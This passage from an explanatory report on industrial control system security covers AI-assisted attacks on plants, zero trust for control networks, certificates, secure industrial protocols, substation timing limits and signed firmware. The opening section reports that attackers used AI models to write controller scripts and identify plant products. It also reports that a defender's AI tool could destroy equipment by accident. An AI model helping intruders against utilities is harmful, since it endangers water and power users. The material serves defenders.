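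Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. The models it used were also weaker than the best of the time, so the amount of help they needed doesn't reliably predict how much newer ones will need. The destroyed PLC suggests that an attacker who only wants to explore a plant could break its equipment by accident, and so could a defender's own AI tool.

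### Speed or capability?

Dragos concludes that current models "do not provide novel ICS [industrial control systems] or OT-specific capabilities". In its view, AI speeds up known techniques and makes control systems more visible to intruders already in an office network. The agencies' Siemens advisory instead calls AI-written scripts "an evolution in threat actor capabilities".

Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "capability". Dragos is asking whether AI has produced a new way of attacking control systems, and in the known cases it has not. The agencies are asking what a given attacker can do. Someone who could not have written a script for a Siemens controller two years ago may now have one that works, which is a new capability for that person. Both sides agree that AI reduces the time and expertise an attack requires. The agencies' meaning is more useful to utilities,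 which face more possible attackers even if the methods are old.

Sources disagree about how much expertise an attacker still needs after getting in. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) quotes Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, who said that reconnaissance is the first half of an operation and "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". Help Net Security argues nearly the opposite, that knowledge of the physical process has always been the scarce ingredient. It compares two attacks on Israeli targets. At a food producer, an intruder opened particular valves in the refrigeration system, so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Repairs took most of a week. ZionSiphon, a malicious program aimed at water plants, was meant to do similar damage, but its sabotage function was unfinished and an error made it delete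 itself.

Which of them is right depends on the kind of harm. The July attackers flooded sites and cut water pressure by changing passwords and addresses, which takes almost no knowledge of water treatment. Destroying a compressor or defeating a safety limit unnoticed takes much more knowledge of the system under attack.

Help Net Security reads too much into the Monterrey case when it cites it as evidence that AI is starting to supply this knowledge. Claude recognised a commercial product with public documentation, which is much easier than knowing which valve will wreck a particular machine. But attackers may be able to close that gap more easily than it seems. The Iranian-affiliated attackers copied the control programs out of American PLCs, and such a program shows much of how a plant works. A capable model could help an attacker interpret it, though none of the cases described here shows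 an attacker doing so.

Even on a modest view of what AI can do, plants have reason to change how they decide which flaws to fix first. Many leave a controller flaw unpatched because exploiting it would take rare skill, but Forescout expects this to become riskier as AI models improve. A plant that can restart a controller only during its yearly shutdown has to judge how hard the flaw will be to exploit a year from now.

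## What does zero trust mean, and how much of it can a control network adopt?

Zero trust means checking each request for access separately, rather than trusting a person, device or program for being on the right network. Later guidance for control networks builds on NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which advises designers to assume that an attacker is already inside the network.

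The idea comes from office computing. Rose and colleagues trace it to the Jericho Forum, which argued in 2004 against relying on a single outer defence, and to John Kindervag, an analyst at the research company Forrester, who coined the name. In a literature review also called *Zero Trust Architecture*, Gambo and Almulhem (2025) found that research took off only in 2020, when the pandemic sent staff home and companies moved more of their work to the cloud. NIST's practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, describes example systems for staff who reach company resources from anywhere. Those users are very different from a SCADA server that polls the same pump controller for fifteen years.

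Rose and colleagues list seven tenets and describe them as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. The right-hand column applies each tenet to the water company with the hill tank.

| Tenet | At the water company |
|---|---|
| Treat every data source and computing service as a resource | Each PLC, the SCADA server and the historian need their own access rules |
| Secure all communication, wherever it takes place | Ordinary Modbus cannot do this without help from a gateway |
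| Grant access one session at a time, with the fewest rights the task needs | Practical for people, but the SCADA server's session never really ends |
| Base decisions on who is asking, with which device and in what circumstances | Practical for logins to servers and the jump host |
| Monitor the condition of every device | Easy for servers; for PLCs, staff mostly have to watch the network traffic |
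| Check identity and permission before every access, and keep rechecking | Dangerous where a failed check could stop an operator from running a pump |
| Collect information about devices and traffic, and use it to improve the rules | Practical if the collection is passive |

### A vendor's request, step by step

Three components control access. The policy engine decides whether to allow it. The policy administrator carries out the decision by setting up the connection or shutting it down. The policy enforcement point is the gateway or software that the traffic has to pass through. One product may do more than one of these jobs.

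Suppose an engineer at the company that maintains the pumping station's PLC wants to change its program from an office in another city. The request could proceed like this:

1. The engineer logs in to the water company's jump host with a password and a code from a phone. The jump host is an enforcement point, so it holds the connection and sends the request to the policy administrator, which forwards it to the policy engine.
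2. The policy engine compares the request with its records and the company's rules, and approves it for two hours.
3. The policy administrator opens a path through the firewall from the jump host to that one PLC.
4. The engineer loads the new program, using programming software on the jump host, which records the session.
5. After two hours, or earlier if monitoring raises an alarm, the policy administrator closes the path.

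The decision in step 2 draws on several kinds of information. The account database shows whether the engineer still works for the vendor and may change this PLC. The device database shows whether the laptop is known and patched, although the water company will know less about a vendor's laptop than about its own laptops. The rules for the PLC might require a second proof of identity and an approved work order. A threat-intelligence feed might report current attacks on that PLC model, and the logs show whether the engineer's earlier sessions looked like this one.

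A policy engine can require a request to meet every criterion, or it can compare a weighted score with a threshold. Rose and colleagues prefer methods that also consider a user's history, because these are more likely to catch a stolen account. Their example is an accountant who suddenly logs in at night from an unfamiliar place. But on the night of a storm, control room operators work odd hours and open screens they rarely use, so their scores would probably fall when they most need access. Fixed criteria seem safer for operators, with scoring reserved for remote users.

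The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, works through an operator's login of this kind in *Zero Trust Security for Electric Operations Technology* (2023). The checks cover the workstation's patches, the operator's role and usual hours, and any recent malware alerts. NERC acknowledges that such controls may look excessive or create operational risk, calling these "fair concerns".

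An attacker who had stolen both the engineer's password and phone could pass every check during the approved two hours, but could reach only one PLC. A traditional VPN login might give the attacker access to the whole control network.

The PLC takes no part in this. Rose and colleagues call the area behind the last enforcement point an implicit trust zone, and compare it to an airport's boarding area, where everyone past the security checkpoint counts as trusted. An intruder who already controls another computer at the pumping station is inside this zone. The remedy is to move the enforcement point closer to the PLC, so that fewer devices share the zone.

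### The April 2026 guide

The joint guide from CISA and its partners adapts this model mainly by placing the checks around old controllers instead of inside them.

CISA advises companies to keep separate identity systems for IT and OT. Many companies manage their Windows accounts with Microsoft's Active Directory, and an intruder who takes over an administrator's account there can usually create or change other accounts. If the control network uses the same directory, the intruder can enter that network too. CISA therefore wants any Active Directory in OT to be fully separate, with no direct trust relationship to the office directory. The company then has to maintain a second set of accounts and remove departing engineers from both directories.

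An old PLC cannot support multi-factor login, such as a code from a phone, but a jump host can. CISA recommends it there even if the plant can use it nowhere else. At the larger Polish heat and power plant, requiring a code at the jump host might have stopped the attacker. CISA also recommends multi-factor authentication for changes to firmware or control logic on critical systems, where the second factor is often the person's physical presence in a locked room.

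The two-hour limit in the vendor example is just-in-time access, which plants already use to confine vendors to maintenance windows. Approval has to come quickly because, CISA warns, delays can affect safety or encourage staff to set up unofficial ways in.

Microsegmentation divides the network into very small parts, which in the guide can be as small as a single data point in a PLC. The SCADA server might be allowed to read and write register 40, which holds the tank's target level, while the historian and an AI forecasting tool might only be allowed to read it. If the PLC cannot enforce these permissions, a firewall that understands Modbus can check the function code and register address of each message. The firewall would block the stray laptop's command to fill the tank to nine metres. But, like a list of permitted addresses, it would allow the same command from a hijacked SCADA server,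 so the plant still needs an upper limit in the PLC's program.

CISA lists one-way data diodes for data that only has to leave the control network, such as the historian copies that feed AI models. A vendor's programming session needs traffic in both directions, so a plant that allows such sessions must also keep a guarded two-way path.

Break-glass accounts have to work while the policy engine is down, so the plant needs to store them locally. CISA asks for written procedures in advance, and for security staff and operators to understand each other's work well enough to avoid accidental disruption.

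### Zones, conduits and devices that cannot take part

Control engineers already had terms for much of this. In IEC 62443, an international series of industrial security standards, a zone is a group of assets with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled channel between zones. *Zero Trust Outcomes Using ISA/IEC 62443 Standards* (2024), from the industry alliance ISAGCA, matches zero trust to these standards. What zero trust protects corresponds to a zone and the permitted traffic to a conduit, while identity, least privilege and monitoring correspond to requirements already in the standards. In its press release for the joint guide, CISA (2026) names establishing zones and conduits as a key focus.

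Zones can divide a network more finely than the Purdue model's levels. The PLCs at the hill tank and the pumping station are both on level 1, but the water company can put them in different zones and control the traffic between them. NERC recommends this for equipment that cannot check access itself, and suggests making each substation a zone or splitting it into several.

CISA adds that each zone should be able to keep running if its outside connections fail, which can affect where the boundary goes. The pumping station's PLC needs the level reading from the hill tank to stop the pumps at the right time. If a firewall between the two sites fails, the pumps need a safe fallback, such as a timer or a float switch.

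CISA's measures fit into this scheme as follows:

| Measure | Place among zones and conduits | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity system | Inside the control network's zones | Access to PLCs that have no user accounts |
| Multi-factor, time-limited login at the jump host | Conduit from outside | Which person is behind a command after it leaves the jump host |
| Rules for single data points | Conduit to the PLC, or the PLC itself | Whether a permitted command is physically sensible |
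| Data diode | Outgoing conduit | Whether the measurements are true |
| Break-glass account | Local login inside a zone | Most of the normal checks, by design |

How closely a control network can check access depends on its equipment. NERC says historians and operator screens usually run on platforms that can enforce access rules themselves, while sensors and PLCs have to rely on a gateway in front of them. Rose and colleagues describe a gateway that serves a whole group of older systems, but warn that it may not be able to protect each one individually. *Industrial Ouroboros* (2025) shows that an intruder can move from one PLC to another through their built-in communication functions, so a zone may be less isolated than its owner thinks. Speed is another limit. NERC says few security products suit teleprotection, the very fast signalling between substations used to disconnect a faulty line.

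ISAGCA and NERC disagree about whether partial zero trust is worth having. ISAGCA says that zero trust "does not work if it is only partially deployed", because attackers will find the gaps. NERC expects utilities to introduce it in stages over several years, and accepts that some old sites may never support it. Utilities would usually start with the control centres and the buffer zone between IT and OT, which have newer computers, more backup equipment and most of the exposed connections.

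NERC's approach is the only practical one for a plant with fifteen-year-old controllers, and a jump host with proper checks is useful even if the PLCs behind it have none. But the Polish attacker reached the smaller heat and power plant through a private mobile network. A utility should therefore find and guard every way in before it writes detailed rules for individual registers.

### When the policy engine is down

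Each check adds a component that can fail. Suppose an operator's login needs an identity service and a policy engine, and each works 99.9% of the time. Each would be down for 0.001 × 8,760 = 8.76 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are working 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8001% of the time, so login is unavailable for about 17.5 hours a year. If the request also has to cross a radio link that works 99.5% of the time, the total rises to about 61 hours.

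Backup copies reduce downtime, but a faulty update or a cut cable can disable both copies of a service at once. If the two failed independently, both would be down for only a millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. Rose and colleagues recommend running the policy components in several places or in a well-protected cloud, but note that a cloud provider can take them offline by mistake. A control network that depends on a cloud policy engine also depends on its internet connection.

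The enforcement point can reduce this dependence by caching an approval and applying it for a fixed time without contacting the policy engine. The NIST tenets leave room for this, since they allow a user to have been evaluated "sometime recently". With an eight-hour cache, an operator who logged in at 6 a.m. can keep working until 2 p.m. even if the policy engine fails at 7 a.m. If the year's 17.5 hours consist of short interruptions, the cache covers most of them. It does not help operators on the next shift, who have no cached approval, and it lets an account the company cancels at noon keep working until 2 p.m. Long caches therefore suit operators in a locked control room better than outside vendors.

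When the cache runs out, the enforcement point must either block access (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). Offices can usually fail closed. NERC says that some control subsystems must fail open because blocked communication could damage equipment or cost lives. Under IEC 62443, security measures must not harm essential functions unless a risk assessment supports it. ISAGCA lists these as the safety functions, the control functions and the operator's ability to see and operate the equipment. Many plants also move to a safe state when they lose communication, so a gateway that blocks the wrong message can stop the process.

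A plant can make this choice separately for each connection. For the water company, a reasonable arrangement would be:

| Connection | If the policy engine is unreachable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SCADA server to PLCs | Fail open, within a fixed list of senders and commands | Operators must be able to see and run the pumps |
| Operator's login in the control room | Use the cached approval, then a break-glass account | Someone must always be able to take control |
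| Vendor's change to a PLC program | Fail closed | The change can usually wait, and a bad program can do lasting harm |
| Office or AI tool reading the historian | Fail closed | The pumps run without it |

The fixed list in the first row matters because, if the gateway let everything through whenever it lost contact with the policy engine, an attacker could remove all the restrictions by taking the engine offline.

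### Measured effects of microsegmentation

The test closest to a control network used real hardware but no PLCs. In *Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network* (2026), Raval, Kim and colleagues connected three small robots and a controlling computer through a commercial segmentation gateway. One author works for ColorTokens, which sells the gateway. The researchers manually marked the robots as infected, and a script moved them into a quarantine segment that blocked all traffic. The controller then sent 17 packets to a quarantined robot and received no replies. When the researchers cleared the mark, the connection returned without a restart.

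This shows that the gateway can block a device on request. It is little evidence that the gateway would stop an attack, because nobody attacked the robots and no detector had to recognise an infection. Raval and colleagues report that healthy devices kept working, but they had marked all three robots as infected, so the controller was the only healthy device left to test. By default the script ran every five minutes, while a forged Modbus command takes a fraction of a second. A total block is harmless for a laboratory robot but would cut operators off from a pump controller. A plant would need a milder quarantine that still lets the SCADA server's readings and commands through.

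Joseph (2025), in *Micro-Segmentation Anomaly Detection in Zero-Trust Software-Defined Network Fabrics*, simulated an office network with five segments and 250,000 traffic records. Adding a segment label to each record raised the F1 scores of two attack detectors from 0.90 to 0.94 and from 0.92 to 0.95. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. The simulated network let all traffic through, so the gain came from the labels and not from containing attackers. False alarms also rose by up to 2% in quiet segments.

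Gambo and Almulhem (2026), in *An Explainable Federated Framework for Zero Trust Micro-Segmentation in IIoT Networks*, used machine learning to sort recorded industrial traffic into segments. The best version reached a purity of 0.9990, meaning nearly every record was placed in a segment made up mostly of records of the same type. They did not enforce the resulting rules on a live network, so the result does not show how often the rules would block a legitimate command.

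*Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (2021) uses a method that is more useful for plants. It compares the networks of a university and a care provider before and after microsegmentation, using their firewall rules to calculate which machines could reach which others. Both networks are office networks, but a water company could do the same calculation for its PLCs without sending them any messages.

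None of the four studies enforced segmentation around working PLCs. The case for microsegmentation in control networks therefore rests mostly on the reasoning that an intruder cannot send a command over a path that a correctly configured firewall blocks. That reasoning is sound, but it is no basis for estimating how often plants configure the rules correctly or how often the rules block something an operator needs.

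### Is it only segmentation with a new name?

ISAGCA acknowledges that some people see zero trust as a rebranding of network segmentation and least privilege. That suspicion is especially reasonable in OT. CISA says that control networks have relied on segmentation for decades, and control engineers already know many of the tools in its guide, such as firewalls, jump hosts and data diodes. ISAGCA's comparison strengthens the suspicion because it matches almost every part of zero trust to an existing IEC 62443 requirement.

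Zero trust adds a decision about each request. A traditional firewall rule permits traffic from one address to another, and it may stay in place for years after the engineer who needed it has left. Under zero trust, a vendor's engineer can reach a PLC during an approved job on Tuesday but not on Wednesday, even with the same address, password and cables. CISA asks plants to treat segmentation as "a dynamic, enforceable security policy" and to keep checking it, because staff misconfigure networks and someone may bridge an air gap.

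At the Polish wind and solar farms, more segments behind the same firewall would not have helped much once the attacker controlled it. Requiring a second proof of identity at the firewall's login page might have helped, unless the attacker got in through a software flaw.

The objection is wrong about people and remote access, where zero trust changes who can get in and for how long, but it is largely right about traffic between a SCADA server and an old PLC. The gateway there still cannot verify who sent a command, so the result is ordinary segmentation with smaller segments. That changes only when the equipment at both ends, or a gateway beside each, can prove its identity, usually with a certificate.

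## How do certificates and signatures protect devices, commands and software?

An old PLC executes any correctly formed command because nothing in the message proves who sent it. Cryptography can supply that proof, and PKI provides the keys, certificates and authorities that let hundreds of devices check it without an engineer setting up trust between each pair by hand.

### Keys, certificates and the chain to a root

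A device that signs messages has two mathematically related keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to create signatures. Anyone may have the public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to create them.

A example with small numbers shows how RSA, a widely used signature method, works. Suppose a pump controller's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. The controller first reduces its message to a hash, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the message. If the hash is 4, the controller calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. The SCADA server calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If an intruder changes the message so that its hash becomes 5, the server's result of 4 no longer matches. Anyone could work out this private key by factoring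 33 into 3 × 11, so real keys typically use numbers more than 600 digits long.

The server also needs to know whose public key it has. A certificate binds the key to a name until a stated date, and a certificate authority signs it. In *From Standard to Practice*, Heinl, Pursche and colleagues recommend a hierarchy of at least three levels for a plant. A root authority signs certificates for issuing authorities, which sign certificates for devices. The company uses the root key so rarely that the key can stay offline in a locked room. Each zone should have its own issuing authority, so that after a break-in the company can cancel that zone's certificates without affecting the others.

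When the pump controller presents its certificate, the SCADA server should check that:

1. every signature in the chain is valid, up to a root the server already trusts;
2. each authority's certificate permits it to issue certificates, since otherwise any pump controller could create identities for others;
3. the certificate covers this use and names the device the server meant to reach;
4. the algorithms are strong enough and nobody has revoked a certificate in the chain;
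5. the controller holds the private key, which it proves by signing fresh data.

Certificates are public and anyone can copy one, so a device must also prove that it holds the matching private key. An office computer would reject an expired certificate, but some plants temporarily accept one to avoid losing contact with equipment.

### A new controller joins the plant

Suppose the water company buys a new controller for its pumping station. IEEE 802.1AR, a standard for device identity, distinguishes the identity a manufacturer installs from those the owner adds later. Enrolment could go like this:

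1. At the factory, the controller creates a key pair inside a protected chip. The manufacturer signs a certificate that contains the controller's serial number.
2. At the water company, an engineer connects the controller to an enrolment server. The server checks the factory certificate and looks for the serial number in the purchase records.
3. The controller creates a second key pair and sends the public key to the server with a request for a certificate.
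4. The issuing authority for the pumping station's zone signs a certificate with the controller's new name and permitted uses.
5. The controller stores this certificate along with the water company's root certificate, which it needs to check the SCADA server's identity.

The factory certificate is not enough by itself, because the manufacturer puts one in every controller it sells, including any that an attacker buys. The second certificate shows that the water company accepted this particular controller.

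According to Heinl and colleagues, IEC 62443 requires components to be able to store both the supplier's and the owner's roots of trust, and to receive the owner's without relying on anything outside their own zone. Some devices cannot generate sufficiently random keys, so the authority must generate them instead. A copy of the private key then exists outside the device, at least for a time, which weakens the proof that only the device could have signed something.

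Real equipment may not support automatic certificate enrolment. Heinl and colleagues tried to give certificates to the controllers in a small test factory. The main Siemens PLC supported neither of the two enrolment protocols they considered, so they had to import its certificate and private key by hand and restart it. A smaller Siemens PLC had no configurable certificate store. They concluded that the manual work could make large installations impractical. The software versions they used are several years old, but much of the equipment in working plants is also several years old.

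### Opening an OPC UA connection

OPC UA is an industrial protocol, released in 2008, through which equipment from different manufacturers can exchange data. Its designers included security from the start. Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues (2020), in *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA*, describe how a connection opens. In the water company's case, the new controller acts as the OPC UA server and the SCADA system as its client:

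1. The SCADA system asks which connections the controller offers. The controller replies with a list of endpoints, each with a security mode and a set of algorithms, and sends its certificate.
2. The SCADA system chooses an endpoint and opens a secure channel. Both sides can now check each other's certificates.
3. The SCADA system starts a session and logs in with a password, certificate or token, unless the controller allows anonymous access.
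4. The controller applies its access rules, which can differ for each value. One user may read the tank's target level, for example, while another may also change it.

The mode determines what an intruder on the network between them can do:

| Mode | Can the intruder read the target level? | Can the intruder change it unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Sign | Yes | No |
| Sign and Encrypt | No | No |

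The table assumes that both sides check certificates. If the SCADA system accepts any certificate, an intruder can present a new one, pose as the controller and read everything the system encrypts for that controller.

Signing a water-level reading without encrypting it is often enough, and it lets monitoring equipment keep reading the traffic. CISA still wants encryption for data that enters or leaves the control network, especially over phone networks and other links that third parties operate.

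Sign uses public-key signatures only while the channel is opening. The two sides then agree on temporary shared secret keys and add a message authentication code (MAC) to each message. The sender computes this short code from the message and a shared key, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check that the codes match. MACs are much faster than public-key signatures. However, because either side could have produced the code, a MAC cannot prove to an investigator which of them sent a command, whereas a signature can show whose key signed it.

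A protocol with good cryptography can still have flaws in its design. *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OPC UA* (Diemunsch, Hirschi and Kremer, 2025) reports several new vulnerabilities, found by analysing a mathematical model of the protocol. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had earlier judged OPC UA secure. The OPC Foundation, which maintains the standard, acknowledged the vulnerabilities and included most of the proposed fixes in its next version. Controllers that implement an older version will need an update to get these fixes.

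### Secure versions of older protocols

Standards bodies have also added security to older protocols, often with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the method that protects web pages. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, a report from the security company Bitsight, describes several of these versions and the obstacles to using them. The main ones compare as follows:

| Secure version | Where the protocol is used | What it adds | Main obstacle |
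|---|---|---|---|
| DNP3 Secure Authentication | Water and electricity SCADA | Version 5 protects important commands with MACs; version 6 uses certificates to agree on keys | Slow deployment by utilities |
| Modbus/TCP Security | PLCs and sensors in most industries | A TLS channel around unchanged Modbus messages | Both ends must support it |
| CIP Security | Factory machinery that uses EtherNet/IP | Encryption and integrity checks, based on TLS | Needs hardware that supports it |
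| IEC 62351 | Power grid protocols, including IEC 104 and IEC 61850 | TLS for ordinary connections and MACs for the fastest messages | Computing load, certificate upkeep and compatibility |

TLS protects data only until the connection ends, whereas DNP3 Secure Authentication authenticates the command itself. In version 5, a controller that receives an important command replies with a random challenge, and the SCADA server must return a MAC calculated from the challenge and the command. An intruder who recorded yesterday's "start pump" exchange cannot reuse it, because today's challenge is different. The MAC also remains valid when the command passes through a radio modem or serial converter that has no security of its own. Version 5 does not hide the command, so a utility that needs secrecy has to add encryption.

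In *A Comparison of Security ICS Communication Protocols*, Clark and Chothia compared OPC UA, DNP3 Secure Authentication version 5, the protocol of newer Siemens controllers, and SSP-21, a more recent design for SCADA. They used a program that searches a model of a protocol for possible attacks. They found SSP-21 the strongest. They also confirmed known weaknesses in the Siemens protocol and discovered others. However, a utility can rarely choose a protocol for its security, because it has to use whatever its controllers support.

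These protocols, like a list of permitted addresses, do not stop an intruder who has taken over the SCADA server, because the intruder can then use the server's keys.

### What a protocol gateway leaves unprotected

If a controller supports no secure protocol, CISA considers a TLS gateway the next best solution. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) describes an experimental example called SigmaServer. It communicates with old devices over Modbus or unprotected OPC UA and collects their values in a shared store. It also runs a separate secure OPC UA server for each old device, so the SCADA system can connect to each one as if it were modern.

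The old devices' own network stays as insecure as before, and *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* calls for additional protection there, such as decoy devices that reveal an intruder. If the water company installs such a gateway in its control room and leaves ordinary Modbus running over the radio link to the pumping station, an intruder on that link can still set the hill tank's target to nine metres. Putting the gateway in the cabinet beside the PLC leaves only a short cable unprotected, but someone who plugs in a laptop behind the gateway can still send the command.

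A gateway also signs whatever it receives. If an intruder changes the tank level on the old side from seven metres to four, the gateway sends the false value to the historian with a valid signature.

In the test factory of Heinl and colleagues, the Siemens PLC supported TLS, but the factory's management software did not. Earlier research had shown that an intruder on the network could alter messages between the two and make the line pick the wrong starting materials without the software detecting it. Heinl and colleagues therefore ran a free TLS program on the same computer as the management software, so that messages were unprotected only inside that computer. This keeps out an intruder who only has access to the network cable, but malicious software on the computer could still change the messages.

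### The 3-millisecond limit

Signatures are hardest to use in electrical substations. When a protection relay detects a short circuit, it has to tell circuit breakers to open before the current damages equipment. In the many substations that use the IEC 61850 standard, the relay does this by sending a GOOSE message, a short announcement that many devices receive at once.

*Protecting Time aware Real Time Traffic in the Smart Grid* lists a limit of 3 milliseconds for messages that trip a breaker, including processing at both ends and transmission across the network. The limit is 10 milliseconds for status changes, 500 for operators' commands and 1,000 for alarms.

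The first edition of IEC 62351-6, the part of the security standard that covers these messages, recommended RSA signatures. *Protecting Time aware Real Time Traffic in the Smart Grid* gives these times for RSA signature operations on two PC processors from the 2000s:

| Processor | 512-bit key | 1024-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium M, 1.7 GHz | 3.9 ms | 6.8 ms |
| Core 2 Duo, 2.2 GHz | 1.5 ms | 4.0 ms |

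With the longer key, signing alone takes both processors longer than the limit allows. Even that key is too short today. Heinl and colleagues recommend the strength of a 3072-bit RSA key, which takes much longer to use. By contrast, a 4-millisecond signature on an operator's command to a pump would still leave almost half a second of the time allowed. Signing time is therefore no reason to leave ordinary SCADA commands unsigned.

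Sampled values, the streams of current and voltage measurements in a substation, are even more demanding. A message is sent every 0.25 milliseconds, according to *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (2026), which makes 4,000 messages a second. At 4 milliseconds per signature, the sender would need 16 seconds of computing time for each second of measurements.

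Published RSA timings do not always measure the same operation. The 2026 paper on sampled values attributes a delay of several milliseconds to checking a signature, but *Authentication of GOOSE Messages under Timing Constraints in IEC 61850 Substations* notes that one set of figures from 2010 covered only signing. RSA signatures are normally much quicker to check than to create. With a common choice of public key, a check takes about 17 large multiplications, while the simplest way of signing with a 1024-bit key takes roughly 1,500, so the sender is more likely to be the bottleneck. *Performance evaluation and analysis of IEC 62351-6 probabilistic signature scheme* timed the checking of several RSA variants and found none fast enough for protection. But it used Python programs, which may run much more slowly than software written for a relay.

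The 2020 edition of IEC 62351-6 switched to MACs, which every device in a group calculates with the same secret key. It also includes procedures against replayed messages, according to iTeh Standards' *EN IEC 62351-6:2020* (2020). MACs appear to meet the time limit comfortably. *Cybersecurity of Sampled Value Messages in Substation Automation System* describes the delay as negligible when a low-cost embedded computer added MACs to measurements. PAC World's *New architecture for GOOSE and SMV messages* reports that a circuit design from the company SoC-e authenticates and encrypts a message in under 7 microseconds, less than a four-hundredth of the limit. That is the vendor's own figure for special hardware, and an ordinary relay would be slower. The sampled-value study also reports that nobody had validated the standard's methods on commercial-grade equipment.

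The faster method is less secure. GOOSE messages can go to hundreds of devices (*Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems*, 2023). If they share one key, an intruder who extracts it from any of them can forge a trip command that appears to come from any other. With signatures, the intruder could impersonate only the device whose private key was stolen. Keeping groups small limits how many devices an intruder can impersonate with a stolen group key. Devices can still use certificates to prove their identity to the server that distributes the group key.

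The 2023 paper proposes a way to keep signatures. Because substation messages are fairly predictable, devices can do some of the cryptographic work in advance and store the results. Faster processors also weaken the case for MACs, since the discouraging RSA figures come from hardware about twenty years old. But substations still contain relays that old, and every device in a group has to handle signatures fast enough.

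### Signed firmware and control programs

Signatures can protect stored software as well as messages, and speed matters little for stored software. A manufacturer calculates the hash of a new firmware file and signs the hash. The controller already contains the manufacturer's public key and uses it to check the signature before installing the file. The same method works for any other file, including an AI model.

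Vardhan and colleagues report that some PLCs install firmware without checking where it came from, which allows an attacker to add malicious code that stays in the device. At the Polish wind and solar farms, the manufacturer offered such a check, but no owner had switched it on. A check also needs to reject old versions, because they still have genuine signatures and an attacker may reinstall one to exploit a known flaw.

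Control programs need a different key because the plant's engineers or contractors write them. One controller in the test factory of Heinl and colleagues came with programming software that could sign or encrypt a project. The signature is most useful if the controller itself rejects unsigned programs. If only the engineer's computer checks, an attacker can load an altered program from another computer. The Iranian-affiliated attackers did much the same at American water utilities, using the manufacturers' own software. A controller that accepted only programs signed with the utility's key would probably have rejected theirs, unless the attackers could switch the check off.

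Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, showed the limits of signature checks. It damaged nearly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while showing operators normal readings. Vanlyssel (2024) writes in *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that it used stolen certificates from two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, to pass as legitimate software. Certificates are public, so the important theft was of the private signing keys. Windows computers correctly found the signatures valid, but this showed only that someone with Realtek's or JMicron's key had signed the files, not that the companies had approved them or that the files were safe.

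Revoking a certificate helps only after someone notices that its signing key has been stolen. Companies can make theft harder by keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key. Heinl and colleagues note that such a module can require several people to authorise use of a very sensitive key.

Signed control programs might not have protected Natanz either. According to Umbelino, Stuxnet hijacked a component of the Siemens programming software on engineers' computers and inserted its instructions into sessions that the PLC already trusted. If the engineers had signed their programs on those computers, Stuxnet could perhaps have altered the code before they signed it. A plant can reduce this risk by having a second engineer compare the program with the approved version on a separate computer before anyone signs it.

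### How owners configure these protections

Secure protocols are of little use if owners leave the security features off. Researchers have measured this by scanning the internet for industrial devices and recording which security options the devices offer.

In August 2020, Dahlmanns and colleagues examined 1,114 OPC UA servers and found deficient settings on 92% of them. About 24% offered only the security mode "None", and another 25% offered nothing better than outdated algorithms. On 44%, anyone could read data without logging in, and in some cases write it too. One writable value was named "rSetFillLevel". The researchers changed nothing, so they do not know whether a new value would have affected the equipment.

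A second study, *Missed Opportunities* (Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2022), scanned the internet in 2021 for systems using ten protocols. It found 967,551 devices and services, of which 6.5% supported TLS or its equivalent. The share was 7.2% for newer protocols but only 0.4% for older ones to which TLS was added later. None of the 30,083 Modbus devices used the secure version, but its specification was then only three years old. About nine in ten of the systems used newer protocols, some of which are also common in consumer devices, so the overall figure is weak evidence about factories and utilities. The figures for Modbus and the other older protocols are more relevant to them.

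Newer installations did not do noticeably better. In *Unconsidered Installations*, Dahlmanns, Heidenreich and colleagues (2024) searched the part of the internet that uses IPv6, the newer address system, where they expected more modern equipment. Only 6.2% of the 6,658 systems they found used TLS.

In the most recent figures, from Bitsight's *OPC UA Exposure Snapshot*, Pinto counted 14,220 exposed OPC UA servers between June 2024 and June 2025. Of the 11,206 that listed their security modes, 28.8% offered only None. Pinto also found that 80% support None and describes them as transmitting data in plain text, but many of these servers also offer a protected mode, which their users may choose.

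The share of servers with no protection seems to have risen from 24% to 29% in about five years, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Dahlmanns and colleagues excluded servers that only list the addresses of others, and Pinto does not mention doing so. Pinto also warns that about 800 of the servers run open-source software that researchers often use for experiments and decoys. The figures are therefore weak evidence that protection has declined, but they show no improvement.

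All these scans covered only devices exposed to the internet, and manufacturers advise against exposing them. Owners who ignore this advice are probably careless about other settings too. Plants behind a proper firewall may be better configured, or their operators may have left security off because they rely on the firewall, and internet scans cannot show which is more common.

Certificates can also give false assurance. In the 2020 study, 385 devices in 24 separate networks presented the same certificate. Dahlmanns and colleagues assume that the devices also shared the same private key, because a device needs the key to open a secure OPC UA channel. Anyone who extracted the key from one device could then impersonate all the others. The manufacturer blamed distributors and owners who had not read or understood the manual, and sent its customers a warning in June 2020. Three months later,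 the researchers saw no change in how those devices were set up.

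## How are keys and certificates kept working over a plant's lifetime?

A controller's certificate will probably need to be renewed several times before the plant replaces the controller. Someone also has to revoke the certificate if its private key is stolen, and eventually replace the cryptographic algorithm it uses. Owners who leave secure protocols switched off often give this work as a reason.

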